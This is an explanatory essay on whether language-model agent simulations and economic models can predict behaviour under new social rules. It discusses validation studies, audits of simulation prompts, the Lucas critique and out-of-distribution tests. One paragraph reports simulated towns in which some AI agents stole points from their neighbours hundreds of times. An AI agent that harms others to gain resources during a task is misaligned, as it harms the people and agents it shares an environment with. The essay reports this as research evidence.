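These results show that the software works, in that information spreads and agents remember whom they have met. But the researchers had no real town of 25 people to compare it with, so the results do not show how quickly real neighbours get to know one another. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2026) warns that believable conversation is not evidence that an agent reaches decisions as a person would. That mistake is easier to make with these agents than with Schelling's coloured counters, which do not resemble people.

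### Repeating the Facebook experiment

A much better test is to simulate a group whose real behaviour has been measured. Shirani and Bayati (2025), in *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents*, did this for the 2010 Facebook voting experiment, in which a reminder showing users friends who had voted increased turnout.

Researchers created 20,000 agents from American census records and placed them at random in a real network of Twitter users. Each agent could then follow or unfollow others to correct odd matches, and chose its interests and close friends. A language model gave every agent a political outlook and a usual likelihood of voting. The simulation ran for 30 rounds, each representing a day before the election. Active agents saw up to five posts, could like or reply to them, and rated their own chance of voting from 0 to 4. On election day, each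 agent received its profile and latest rating, and answered 1 to vote or 0 to stay home.

In the simulation, some agents saw a plain appeal to vote, and others saw the same appeal with a count of likely voters and the names of up to six users they followed who planned to vote. In the real experiment, the plain message had no detectable effect and the social one raised turnout. The simulation's results were similar. Turnout was 5.6 percentage points higher when every agent saw the social message than when none did, compared with 1.2 points for the plain message.

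The simulation got the sizes of the effects badly wrong, however. Within a single run, turnout was 3.9 percentage points higher among agents who saw the social message than among those who did not. The corresponding effect on Facebook was 0.39 points, a tenth as large. The simulation also underestimated influence between friends relative to the message's direct effect. On Facebook, the message produced about 60,000 votes directly and 280,000 through people's friends, or 4.7 indirect votes for each direct one, compared with 0.4 in the simulation.

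Scaling the results down cannot fix both of these errors. If a researcher knew that the simulation exaggerated direct effects tenfold, they could correct for this and get the true figure of 60,000 direct votes. But the simulated ratio of indirect to direct votes would then predict about 24,000 votes through friends, less than a tenth of the real number. Estimating this indirect effect is the main reason to run a social simulation, since a silicon sample could estimate the direct one.

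Shirani and Bayati offer several explanations. Their agents saw the message over 30 days, while Facebook users saw it only on election day. Some other campaigns to raise turnout have had effects of 1 to 10 per cent. The agents also had no distractions and no life outside the network, and Shirani told Kwok that seeing his wife vote would mean a lot to him. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers came up with them after they knew the Facebook result. A founder simulating a new village would have no such result to help them work out which parts of life the model had left out.

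Even the fact that the language models got the direction right is weaker evidence than it seems. The Facebook study appeared in 2012 and became famous, so the models may well have learned from accounts of it that social messages work better. The prompt also listed users who planned to vote and then asked, "Will you?", which may have encouraged the models to say yes.

### Why accurate people can make an inaccurate group

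Small faults in individual agents can grow as the agents interact, or pull the whole group towards a false consensus. Taillandier and colleagues call this general problem the micro-to-macro validity gap.

Suppose that sharing income would by itself lead each villager to work two hours less a week. Villagers also copy one another, so each cuts a further fraction *c* of the average cut. If the average cut is *x*, then *x* = 2 + *cx*, which gives *x* = 2 ÷ (1 − *c*). Everyone works 10 hours less when *c* is 0.8 and 20 hours less when it is 0.9. A simulation could therefore get each villager's own reaction exactly right and still predict twice the true loss of work because it set *c* at 0.9 instead of 0.8. Interviewing villagers separately would reveal the two hours, but it might reveal nothing about *c*, which depends on what they do when they see each other working less.

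Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, point to influences outside the agents. Results can depend on who meets whom, what each agent knows at the start and the order in which the software lets them act. This order can decide the outcome, though programmers may treat it as a technical detail. For example, nine villagers might meet to discuss buying a tractor, with five for it and four against. Each gives an honest opinion unless one side is already ahead by two, in which case they go along with that side. The village unanimously rejects the tractor if two opponents speak first, and unanimously approves it if two supporters do. A simulation could therefore describe every villager perfectly and still get the village's decision wrong.

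In a real village, factors such as age, confidence or who owns the hall determine who speaks first. Li and Tao argue that modellers have to represent these surroundings explicitly, along with the rules and incentives that shape what people can do. Many simulations instead give each agent a personality and let the agents talk. This would be a serious omission for an experiment in living, because the founders of a village mostly change the surroundings, such as the rules about property and work, rather than people's personalities.

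### What the audits found

Other researchers have asked whether the group behaviour in published simulations comes from the agents' interactions. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025, September 2026 version) examined 576 simulations from 350 papers. It gave the prompts from these simulations to six recent language models and asked them what each study was about. The models identified the purpose in 65.2 per cent of cases. They also judged that 50.6 per cent of the prompts steered the agents towards a particular outcome. This figure is rough because the models agreed only moderately with human judges and tended to count ordinary personality descriptions as steering.

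The audit then repeated five of the studies with cleaner designs. In one, agents passed on fake news. The original prompt had told them that humans show confirmation bias and that they should too. Without that instruction, the share of agents who believed the news fell from 56 to 33 per cent. Another study tested the idea that groups of three settle into stable patterns, as when two people become friends because they share an enemy. When agents received a list of who liked whom, as in the original study, 61 per cent of the groups reached a stable pattern. When agents had to work out the relationships from conversation, the figure dropped to 34 per cent.

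Agents in a third study passed a message down a chain with surprising accuracy, but the prompt had asked them to be as accurate as possible. When the auditors removed that request, the message changed faster. Agents' tendency to follow the majority also weakened when they heard opinions in a discussion instead of reading a tally. Only the fifth result held up. A few agents still collected a large share of the connections as a social network grew, even when newcomers could not see how popular everyone was.

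These reruns show that the original designs helped produce the results. Because they mainly compared one simulation with another, they do not establish that the cleaner versions are closer to human behaviour. The message chain may have become more lifelike, though, since people do garble messages.

Agents may also not need to be unaware of an experiment's purpose, since volunteers in a real income-sharing village would know it, and many would have joined because they believed in it. Awareness becomes a problem when a model recognises a textbook study and reproduces the textbook's result. In the test of three-way friendships, agents sometimes cited the relevant theory in their reasoning before choosing whom to befriend. The problem may get worse as models improve. An earlier set of models had guessed the purpose 50.8 per cent of the time, though that figure came from a pilot review of only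 39 papers.

Another kind of audit tests whether results change when researchers alter something that should not matter. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do well if both cooperate but each is tempted to cheat. They described the same strategic personality in plain prose, in bullet points or in a table. With GPT-5.2, changing the format shifted the cooperation rate by as much as 76 percentage points. The same change shifted another model's rate by 1 point. Ye and colleagues conclude that researchers must test each claim on each model, with stricter tests for claims about policy than for exploratory ones.

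The choice of model can also change what happens to a whole simulated town. Huxiu's *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, describes five virtual towns that the company Emergence AI set up under identical conditions, with ten agents each. The agents needed points to buy energy, and could either earn them by winning their neighbours' votes or steal them. All ten Claude agents survived 15 days without committing a crime. All ten Gemini agents also survived, but they committed 683 crimes. The GPT agents committed only two crimes, but all died within a week because they failed to earn enough points. The Grok agents committed 183 crimes and died after about four days. Huxiu describes one run of each town, so chance may explain part of the difference, but a researcher who had run only one town could have drawn a confident conclusion about human nature from it.

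People are also sensitive to presentation, so a simulation that never reacted to wording would be unrealistic. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) therefore separated changes in content from changes in layout. Across 12 models, changes in content, such as describing the choices in moral terms, altered behaviour in 56 of 111 comparisons. Changes in layout alone did so in 8 of 71, but some of those effects were large. Listing two actions in the opposite order reduced one model's cooperation by 58 points.

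Bin Tareaf also compared the agents with published results from human experiments. The experiment most relevant to the village is a game in which four players each receive 20 points a round and decide how many to put into a common pool. Each point in the pool gives every player 0.4 points, so the group receives 1.6 points but the contributor gets back only 0.4. People usually start by contributing about half their points and contribute less in later rounds. Eight of the 11 models with usable data matched people's opening contributions, but none matched their contributions after ten rounds.

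A model that is right only about the first round is of limited use to the village's founders, because people who leave a commune rarely do so on the first day. The 12 models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, and the strongest current models might do better. But Park and colleagues' results with Claude Opus 5.5 suggest that games with real money are still difficult for those models too, even without ten rounds of interaction.

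### Models trained to imitate people

The best reply to these findings is that most of the tests used the wrong kind of model. Companies train chatbots to be helpful, which makes them agreeable, articulate and much like one another, while people are often none of these things. In *ODYSSIM*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a model to behave like people. They started with a model that had not yet been trained as an assistant and trained it on 21.4 million interactions from 62 collections, including online discussions, film dialogue and psychology experiments. They then trained it further on particular tasks, such as playing a described character.

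The resulting model, OSim, is small, with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It ranked first or tied for first on 8 of 23 tests of human simulation, more than any leading general model. It writes shorter sentences than chatbots do and uses fewer of their stock phrases. On a test of how users react to an AI assistant, which was not part of its training, it scored 93.2, compared with 93.5 for real users. These results are strong evidence that some of the gap between simulated and real people comes from how companies train chatbots, and that different training can narrow it.

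Training on human responses also improved predictions in two other projects. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained a model on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments, and its predictions for new studies matched people's responses 36 per cent better. Park and colleagues trained a smaller model on other participants' interviews and answers, which raised its accuracy on the General Social Survey to 75.2 per cent, about four points below the participants' own consistency. This model also restored more of the missing variety than Claude Opus 5.5 did.

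The gains were smaller on the tasks that matter most for the village. In the economic games, Park and colleagues' trained model went from too selfish to too generous and gave the same answer for nearly everyone. The purpose-built European model matched Claude Opus 5.5 on familiar kinds of survey, but on new questions its distance from the real answers was 4.7 per cent, compared with 3.3 per cent for Opus. Training on human data may therefore help less when the question is new. Bin Tareaf also found that most models adjusted poorly when the payoffs of a familiar game changed.

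Combining language models with older rule-based models might also improve the simulations. In the village, ordinary code could keep track of the harvest, the common fund and who has left, while a language model decides what people say and do. This would prevent an agent from spending money that the village does not have. Taillandier and colleagues think such hybrids are promising, but warn that careful accounting can make agents seem credible when nobody has checked their behaviour.

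OSim's tests mostly cover conversations and individual choices, so its success is little evidence that it can simulate how groups behave. Researchers could also try to train models on group behavior, but they would need records of many whole communities. Kolluri and colleagues could draw on 400,491 participants because each person's responses counted separately. A village of 200 people who pool their incomes for five years would provide plenty of data about individuals, but only one example of how such a community turns out.

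## The Lucas critique: whether behaviour stays the same when the rules change

An experiment in living changes the rules that people live under, but researchers have to build their simulations from records of people under other rules. Economists ran into this problem in the 1970s, when governments wanted to use statistical models of the national economy to choose policies that nobody had tried. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the American economist Robert Lucas argued that such a model could forecast very well and still be useless for choosing a policy.

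His colleague Thomas Sargent (1980), in *Rational Expectations and the Reconstruction of Macroeconomics*, explained the point with American football. A team has four attempts to gain ten yards. If it is still well short on the fourth attempt and is in its own end of the field, it nearly always kicks the ball away. Someone who knew nothing about the game could correctly predict the kick from a season's records. If the league then allowed six attempts, the prediction would fail, because a team with two more attempts left would have no reason to give up the ball on the fourth.

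### Lucas's argument

The argument has four premises:

1. The equations in an economic model summarise how people make decisions, such as how much of their income to spend.
2. People make those decisions partly on the basis of what they expect to happen.
3. What it makes sense to expect depends on the policy in force.
4. People who come to understand a new policy will therefore decide differently.

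It follows that equations measured under the old policy will not describe behaviour under the new one. Lucas concluded that simulations with the leading models of his day "can, in principle, provide no useful information" about what a change of policy would actually do. He was not complaining that economists had measured badly. Even if the equations described the old behaviour perfectly, the behaviour itself would change. (People may also react to a published forecast, which is a separate problem.)

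Lucas's first example is household spending, and it draws on a theory of Milton Friedman's. Suppose that people spend 90 per cent of any income they expect to last and save any windfalls. If three-quarters of the variation in their past incomes came from lasting changes and a quarter from windfalls, a statistician will find that they spend 0.9 × 0.75, or about 68 cents, of each extra dollar. This describes the past correctly, but a government that uses it to predict the effect of a tax cut will be wrong. People will spend 90 cents of each extra dollar if they expect the cut to last, and almost nothing if they know it is for one year only.

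Lucas praised the forecasting record of the models he was attacking, and attributed it to forecasters re-estimating their equations and adjusting them to recent errors. These repeated adjustments suggested to him that the true values of the parameters were drifting. If a parameter wanders at random by about 1 per cent a quarter, a forecast for the next quarter will be off by only about 1 per cent. Random steps add up with the square root of their number, so after 100 quarters the typical error is 10 per cent and still growing. Accurate forecasts for the next quarter are therefore weak evidence that a model can predict life under a different policy for 25 years. Lucas thought that some of the drift came from people adapting to changes around them, in which case it would not be random.

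### Inflation and unemployment

The best-known case is the relation between inflation and unemployment. In the data available in the 1960s, unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher. Lucas and Sargent, quoted in the blog post *what did lucas and sargent mean* (2015), recalled that the leading models of 1970 linked steady inflation of 4 per cent to unemployment below 4 per cent. The economists who built the models, and many others, recommended that governments aim for this combination.

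A simple example shows how the relation could hold for years and then fail. Suppose unemployment is 5 per cent when inflation is as expected, and falls by half a point for each point of unexpected inflation. Workers who expect prices to rise by 2 per cent agree to wages to match. If prices rise by 4 per cent instead, firms' revenue grows faster than their wage bills, so they hire more people and unemployment falls to 4 per cent. A statistician who studies a period when people always expected about 2 per cent will find a dependable trade-off. But once the government tries to keep inflation at 4 per cent permanently, workers come to expect it and ask for bigger pay rises. Unemployment returns to 5 per cent, while inflation stays at 4 per cent.

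In the 1970s the United States had inflation above 10 per cent and its worst slump since the 1930s. Sargent counted this as a failure of the models built in the late 1960s, which economists had used to predict the effects of unprecedented deficits and money creation.

Many Keynesian economists, whose models Lucas was criticising, did not accept this. Sergi, in a history of the dispute, describes how they re-examined the data and argued that the numbers in their equations had stayed stable through the decade. They thought supply shocks explained the combination of inflation and unemployment more simply. They accepted that Lucas was right in principle, but thought the effect he described was too small to matter in practice.

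The size of the effect is an empirical question, and Lucas expected people to adapt slowly in most cases. A small change in a tax rate may barely change behaviour. But the founders of an income-sharing village want to abolish individual pay, which most theories of work treat as a main reason people work. The Keynesian reply is therefore least reassuring for the kind of change Mill wanted people to try.

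### Ten members who share equally

Suppose a farm worker chooses her effort *e* to maximise *kwe* − *e*²/2, where *w* is what each unit of effort produces and *k* is the share of her product that she keeps. She takes home *kwe*, and *e*²/2 is the burden of the work, which grows faster the harder she works. One more unit of effort brings her *kw* and adds about *e* to the burden, so she stops when *e* = *kw*.

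If *w* is 10 and a landlord takes a fifth of the crop, *k* is 0.8. Her effort is 8, she produces 80, and she takes home 64. Suppose a researcher watches her for many years. The weather moves *w* up and down between 8 and 12, and her effort is always 0.8 times *w*. The researcher uses this rule to forecast her effort perfectly every year. The 0.8 comes from her contract with the landlord, even though it looks like a fact about her character.

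Ten such workers then buy out the landlord and split everything they produce equally. The researcher's rule still gives an effort of 8, so it predicts that each will produce 80 and, with no rent to pay, take home 80. But each now keeps only a tenth of what she adds to the total, so *k* is 0.1 and her effort falls to 1. Each produces 10 and takes home 10. Under the landlord, each worker's take-home minus the burden of the work was 32. The rule predicts that this will rise to 48, but it falls to 9.5.

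The members may understand this and still be unable to change it. If everyone put in an effort of 8, each would get 80. But if one member raises her effort from 1 to 8 while the others stay at 1, she adds 70 to the total, receives 7 of it, and bears an extra burden of 31.5.

The usual remedy is to model what people want and what constrains them, then work out how they would behave under each set of rules. Someone who knew the formula could put in *k* = 0.1 and get the right answer without founding a village. Sargent describes a research programme like this, in which the people in the model understand the rules they face and adjust to them. Lucas's argument is therefore compatible with simulation, but only if the simulation starts from something that will still be true after the rules change.

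The formula may not meet that requirement. Real kibbutzim, the Israeli communes that long shared income equally, could hardly have survived if their members had cut their work by seven-eighths. Perhaps our worker also cares about the other members, and values a unit for one of them as much as a fraction *a* of a unit for herself. She did not care about the landlord, so this made no difference while he took the rest of her crop. Under equal shares, nine-tenths of what she adds goes to people she cares about, so her effort becomes *kw* + *a*(1 − *k*)*w*. If *a* is 0.5, that is 1 + 4.5 = 5.5, and she produces 55.

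The selfish formula and the generous one fit the years under the landlord equally well, because both give an effort of 0.8*w*. For the new arrangement, they predict outputs of 10 and 55 respectively. More data from the old arrangement would not help the researcher choose between them.

### Lockdowns and cautious citizens

A policymaker who treats behaviour as fixed can go wrong even while updating the model with new data. Bisin and Moro (2020) show this in *Spatial-SIR with Network Structure and Behavior*, using a simulated epidemic among 26,600 people who divide each day between the city, school or work, and home. People go out less as infections rise, starting with the most cautious. By the model's formula, about 24 per cent avoid the city when 1 per cent of the population is infectious, and about 42 per cent when 10 per cent is. Some firms and schools also send people home. This caution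 lowers the peak share of the population infected at once from 45 per cent to 32 per cent.

Bisin and Moro then imagine a government whose model leaves out this caution. It plans to lock down when 3.5 per cent of people are infected and expects infections to peak at about 13 per cent, but they peak at about 8 per cent. The government concludes that people are meeting less than it had assumed, corrects its model, and calculates how far infections must fall before it can reopen without pushing them above 13 per cent.

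The corrected model treats the lower level of contact as permanent. The government reopens when infections fall to about 1 per cent. People stop being careful because so few others are ill, and the second wave reaches 14 per cent. If the target was the most that hospitals could handle, hospitals have spare beds in the first wave and too few in the second.

Founders who fitted a model of their village to its first-year results could make the same mistake. If members worked hard that year because they feared running out of food, a model that recorded them as hard workers would be wrong once the storeroom was full.

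The size of the error depends on how the lockdown is designed. When the lockdown starts at 5 per cent instead of 3.5, the same procedure produces a second wave close to the government's target. When each of nine neighbourhoods has its own lockdown, the second wave exceeds the target by more than 40 per cent. Bisin and Moro also compare one simulation with another, and their cautious citizens still follow a fixed curve that links caution to infections. Real people might relax because a lockdown made them feel safe, or get tired of staying in, so the Lucas critique could apply to the curve too.

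### The AI Economist

Researchers can let agents learn how to behave under each new rule instead of writing such a curve. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) did this for income tax in *The AI Economist*. They write that their method "does not suffer from the Lucas critique" because the agents and the policy adapt to each other.

Their agents live on a grid, where they gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. Some earn much more than others from building. Each agent learns by reinforcement, trying different actions and gradually doing more of whatever raises its score. The score rises with the coins the agent has after tax and falls with the work it has done. A second kind of program, the planner, sets tax rates at the start of each of ten simulated years, and the revenue goes back to the agents in equal shares. The planner learns in the same way, but its score measures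 the welfare of the whole population.

Training is unstable when the agents and the planner are both learning. Each time the planner changes a tax, the agents' latest habits may stop working well, and the planner cannot evaluate the tax until they have adjusted. Zheng and colleagues therefore phased in the penalty for working and then taxes, and trained the agents under random tax rates before the planner began to learn.

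They first tested the method in a simple economy where each agent makes a single decision. The planner set nearly the same taxes as the economist Emmanuel Saez's formula, which is known to be optimal in that case. On the grid with four agents, the planner's taxes outperformed Saez's by 8 per cent on a welfare measure that gives extra weight to people on low incomes, and by 12 per cent on equality multiplied by productivity. With ten agents, the gains were 2 per cent and 8.6 per cent.

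The agents also responded to taxes in ways nobody had programmed. High earners learned to earn a lot in some years and little in others, so more of their income fell into brackets with low rates. A higher tax on the best builder reduced the incomes of the two least skilled agents, who did not pay it, because the builder bought less wood and stone.

These side effects made the usual statistical estimate misleading. Saez's formula depends on how strongly people's incomes respond when they keep more of what they earn. A standard estimate of this response from the simulation's records was 0.87, but the formula produced the best taxes when Zheng and colleagues set it to about 3. An economist in the simulation who relied on the standard estimate would have chosen the wrong tax, even with perfect records.

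Zheng and colleagues are right that their agents do not carry old habits into a new tax system. Such agents could learn in the village of ten, without being told, that an effort of 1 gives the highest score. But they would learn this because a researcher had scored them by *kwe* − *e*²/2, a formula that training does not change. If the real members cared about one another, the agents would learn the wrong behaviour just as thoroughly.

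The simulated agents' options are fixed as well. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls the tax results "suggestive rather than decisive", partly because they assume that agents can respond only through the actions in the model. A real high earner might emigrate, hide income or campaign against the tax. Rawat also notes that when researchers in this field report that a simulation has converged, they usually mean that more training stopped changing the agents' behaviour, which does not prove that the simulation reached the equilibrium they were looking for. Real taxpayers may never get near that equilibrium either, because they live through a reform once, without a billion rounds of practice.

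Zheng and colleagues do not recommend their taxes to any government, and they warn that their conclusions do not apply to any real economy. They say researchers would first need more realistic simulations matched to real data. Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021) took a step in that direction in *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, which simulates the COVID-19 pandemic using a model fitted to American data. Its agents represent the 50 states and Washington, D.C., and its planner represents the federal government. They still concede that utility is hard to measure and that people may not act as if they were maximising it. As the example of the worker and her landlord showed, a closer fit to past data does not remove this difficulty.

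### Reasoning about a rule and living under it

Language-model agents can respond to a new rule without being given a formula for what people want. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2026) argues that such agents are "less susceptible" to Lucas's critique because they can reason about a change instead of following a fixed rule of behaviour.

One of their own simulations supports this. They asked 43 language models to choose between two applicants for a dishwashing job. The applicant with no experience asked for $13 an hour, and the one with a year's experience asked for between $12 and $17. In half the cases, a $15 minimum wage raised any request below that amount. The experienced applicant then cost at most $2 an hour more than the other, instead of up to $4 more, and the models hired the experienced applicant 8 percentage points more often.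 Horton had found the same shift among real employers in an online labour market.

The models did not need to be told how employers respond to a minimum wage. The size of their response was less dependable, since it more than tripled when the prompt mentioned that dishwashers typically ask for $12. The models also had to hire someone, so the simulation could not test the real experiment's other main result, that employers hired almost as many people as before.

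Choosing a dishwasher is a single decision, and everything relevant to it fits into a few lines. A member of the village could work out just as quickly that she will keep a tenth of what she adds, but over the next year she would learn things that are not in the rule. She might find that the neighbours notice when she is late, or that she minds idlers much more than she expected. Her effort at the end of the year would depend on these discoveries as well as on the share she keeps, and the discoveries could raise or lower it.

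Horton and colleagues have a partial answer. The text used to train a model includes people's private reasoning and records of what they bought, as well as statements meant to impress others. This matters because economists traditionally distrust what people say and prefer to watch what they do. A model may therefore have learned a good deal about how people come to feel about a rule, if enough of them have written about it.

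The model's training data will also include economists' explanations of why people who share equally will shirk, and an agent might simply act them out. Horton and colleagues see no harm in agents that follow a theory, provided the theory is correct. But the founders of the village do not know whether this theory is correct.

They also discuss a language model that Vafa and colleagues trained on taxi rides in New York. It predicted routes accurately, but the map implied by its answers left out some streets and included others that don't exist, and it did much worse when the researchers added detours. Horton and colleagues reply that a model with clear instructions and regular updates about its surroundings can navigate without a complete map. Simulated villagers could likewise get regular updates about the village, but the model would still have to predict accurately how a person reacts to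 them.

Bin Tareaf found that most of 12 small models adjusted poorly when the payoffs of a familiar game changed, which is the nearest thing to a direct test. A more informative test would follow real people for some months before and after a rule change, then check whether agents built from the earlier months' data adjusted in the same way. Horton and colleagues agree that results from simulated people still need to be confirmed with real people.

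*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines language models with the two-level design. Up to 100 simulated workers, with descriptions drawn from American census data, chose their weekly hours while a planner adjusted their taxes. In one version, the workers voted each year on whether to replace the planner. Karten and colleagues write that this "mitigates the Lucas critique", because the rules can then change along with the economy.

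But Lucas asked whether a model correctly predicts how people respond to new rules, and a simulation that changes its rules more often has more chances to get those responses wrong. These workers also still maximise a formula supplied by the researchers, which in one version includes a penalty when the language model judges that the worker would be dissatisfied. In one sample prompt, a worker reads that cutting its hours lowered its utility and that it should therefore work more. Much of the adjustment thus comes from the researchers' instructions and is weak evidence of how people would adjust.

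### When the rules change what people want

All these remedies rely on something that stays the same when the rules change, usually the utility function, the formula for what people want. But living in a community can change what its members want. Mill took this view in the *Principles of Political Economy* when he answered the objection that people who share equally will shirk. He replied that people are capable of far more public spirit than his age supposed, and that large groups can learn to feel the public interest as their own.

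In the village of ten, effort under equal shares is 1 + 9*a*, where *a* is how much a member cares about the others. Members who arrive with *a* at 0.5 work 5.5. If years of shared meals and harvests raise *a* to 0.8, they work 8.2 and produce 82 each, slightly more than they did under the landlord. If they come to resent one another and *a* drops to 0.1, they work 1.9 and produce 19 each. The sharing rule stays the same throughout, and the members always do what best serves their aims. In either case, a founder who measured *a* perfectly when the members arrived would still mispredict the village's output a few years later.

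An economist could answer that the simulation only needs one more equation. For example, *a* could rise by 0.1 per year while average effort is above 5 and fall by 0.1 per year while it is below 5. The simulation would again have a fixed part, and could track the members' feelings as well as their work. This is reasonable, and some desires, such as those for food and rest, probably change so little that a modeller can treat them as fixed.

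But the new equation needs its own evidence. Records of people who work for wages don't show how fast people come to care about others with whom they share everything, so the numbers would have to come from communities that have tried it. A small error could also reverse the prediction, as with the five members who pooled their pay. Members who start with *a* at 0.5 work 5.5 and become more generous each year, while members who start at 0.4 work 4.6 and become less generous.

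Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies*, surveyed simulated economies and found that those in which the agents and institutions themselves evolve are still rare. They propose a blueprint for better simulations that updates the agents' beliefs, their assets and the institutions they live under at every step. Its basic equations have no separate term for changes in what the agents want.

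In a real village, people's wants change without anyone having to model the process, which is a considerable advantage. But Lucas's argument also limits what outsiders can learn from the village. Its members volunteered, and they know they could go back to working for a wage. If a whole country shared its income, most people would not have volunteered and would have nowhere else to earn. Members' behaviour also depends on how long they expect the trial to last. If they think the village will close after five years, they may keep up their old trades and put money aside, much as households save a tax cut they know is temporary. Their behaviour would be good evidence about five-year trials, but much weaker evidence about what their children would do if they grew up sharing everything and expected that to continue.

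## Behaviour that no record contains

The Lucas critique applies even when people respond to a new rule in a way that someone who knew their aims could have worked out. An experiment in living may also lead people to do things that nobody has ever recorded anyone doing. Statisticians call a case out of distribution when it is unlike the data behind a model, so that the model's past accuracy does not guarantee accuracy there. There are four degrees of novelty, which we can illustrate with the income-sharing village:

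- New people under old rules: a second village copies the first one's constitution.
- New rules in a familiar kind of situation: villagers who already pool all their pay decide to pool only 80 per cent.
- A new kind of situation: people who have only ever worked for wages start to share everything.
- A practice for which no concept exists yet: the villagers settle their quarrels in a way so unfamiliar that they need a new word for it.

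Opinion surveys mostly test simulations on new people. Two recent projects tested them on new rules as well, using games played for money.

### New rules for a familiar game

*General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2026) starts from a game designed by the economists Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. The safe choice is 20. Someone who expects the other player to choose 20 should ask for 19, someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on, so a player's number suggests how many steps ahead they have thought.

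People most often asked for 17, while GPT-4o with no special instructions nearly always asked for 19. Manning and Horton wrote instructions for agents that think ahead to different depths, and looked for the mixture of agents that best matched the choices of fewer than 200 human players. They then tested this mixture on two variants of the game. On a measure of mismatch where 0 means the simulated and human choices have the same distribution, the mixture scored 0.15 and 0.28, compared with 0.93 and 0.95 for GPT-4o alone.

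Testing on the variants was essential, because agents that were each told to pick one particular number every time had fitted the original game perfectly. The right mixture of these agents could reproduce any set of human choices, but they kept picking the same numbers when the rules changed. The best mixture of agents playing historical figures, which was 89 per cent Julius Caesar, fitted poorly even on the original game.

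Manning and Horton next varied six features of the game, including the range of numbers, the size of the bonus and the rule for winning it. The possible combinations gave 883,320 games, some cooperative and others zero-sum. They drew 1,500 games at random and recruited 4,500 people to play one each.

The agents, which Manning and Horton had built months earlier, gave people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as GPT-4o alone did. If GPT-4o gave a player's choice a 10 per cent chance, for example, the agents would typically give it about 15 per cent. They also did better than two standard theories, giving the actual choices 1.38 times as much probability as Nash equilibrium, in which each player makes the best reply to the other, and 1.48 times as much as the cognitive hierarchy model, which assumes that people think ahead to different depths.

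This is strong evidence that simulated people can cope with new rules, at least for a first move. Each person played only once, so nobody could learn from the other player or come to resent them.

Because the 1,500 games were a random sample, the average result also holds, within a known margin of error, for the games that nobody played. This inference covers only games on the list. To make a similar inference about income-sharing villages, researchers would have to list the possible constitutions, choose some at random and set up a village under each. Six rules with five options each would give 15,625 constitutions, and testing 100 of them in villages of 200 people would require 20,000 volunteers. Even then, the researchers would know how well the simulation did on average, but not whether it was right about any particular village.

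### When knowledge of people carries over

Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, asked which facts about people remain useful when the rules change. They used three families of games. In public-goods games, players decide how much to put into a common pool. In bargaining games, three players trade chips that are worth different amounts to each player. The third family is number games from Manning and Horton's research.

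Na and colleagues had a language model read the records of earlier players and score each player from 0 to 10 on traits such as willingness to punish others. A second model then played the games using these profiles. The researchers picked the trait that most improved the match with real players and tested it on different people playing under different rules. On their scale for this match, 0 is an uninformed guess and 100 is about as close as a second group of real players would come.

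| Family of games | No profile | Best single trait | All traits | Best general-purpose persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | −1.0 | 65.5 | 62.5 | 18.6 |
| Bargaining | 40.5 | 77.5 | 53.1 | 50.8 |
| Number games | 12.2 | 73.5 | 70.8 | 37.1 |

In the public-goods games, the most useful trait was how sharply players cut their contributions after others behaved badly. Adding all the other traits gave no clear benefit there and made the bargaining simulation worse. General descriptions of people, including demographic backstories, helped much less. The village's founders might find it more useful to know how an applicant reacted the last time a housemate shirked than to know their age, job and education.

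Each simulated player in the new public-goods games got a profile from an earlier game that matched the new one in whether players could talk, reward and punish. The simulation therefore never had to predict how people would behave when, for example, punishment became possible for the first time.

The score of 73.5 for the number games comes from pooling the choices in all games with the same type of bonus. But when Na and colleagues compared the predictions with people's choices in each game separately, the simulation did better without profiles than with them.

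Suppose that ten villages share all their income and ten share half, and that eight of the first group and two of the second fail. A simulation that predicts two failures in the first group and eight in the second gets the total right, but a founder who used it to choose between the two rules would choose the worse one.

Na and colleagues also used profiles from one family of games to simulate another, which is the closest they came to testing a new kind of situation. Profiles from the number games lowered the public-goods score from −1.0 to −68.0, far below what an uninformed guess would score. Profiles from the public-goods games and from the bargaining games each improved scores in the number games, and the other three transfers made no clear difference.

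Thin records may explain some of the damage, because a number-game profile is based on a single choice, while a public-goods profile draws on several rounds with other people. But even detailed records of wage work could mislead the village's founders in the same way. All three families of games involve strangers, explicit rules and modest sums of money, so they probably resemble one another more than a wage job resembles life in the village.

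### Staying near tested ground

Horton and colleagues hold that no statistical procedure can guarantee accuracy in a new setting without a correct model of what causes the behaviour. Ordinary statistical guarantees assume that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. If the new cases come from a different source, the old ones cannot show which patterns will still hold.

Suppose, to take an example from Manning and Horton, that people with $20 to share with a stranger give away between $6 and $9. An agent told to pick a number from 6 to 9 may match them as well as an agent told to be self-interested but fair. When there is only $5 to share, the instruction to pick from 6 to 9 makes no sense. A researcher who tested both instructions on a held-back half of the $20 results would not discover this, because both would pass.

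Horton and colleagues therefore advise researchers to base agents on a theory of what drives the behaviour, check them against real people in related settings, and then use them in similar settings. They place more trust in simulations of situations that people have written about a lot. For settings less like those already checked, they recommend using simulations to suggest hypotheses that researchers can then test with real data.

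This is sensible advice, but nobody has a general way to measure how close two settings are. In the five-member village, lowering the lowest share of their earnings that members would accept from 70 to 60 per cent cut departures from three to none. Two constitutions that look nearly identical could have very different results.

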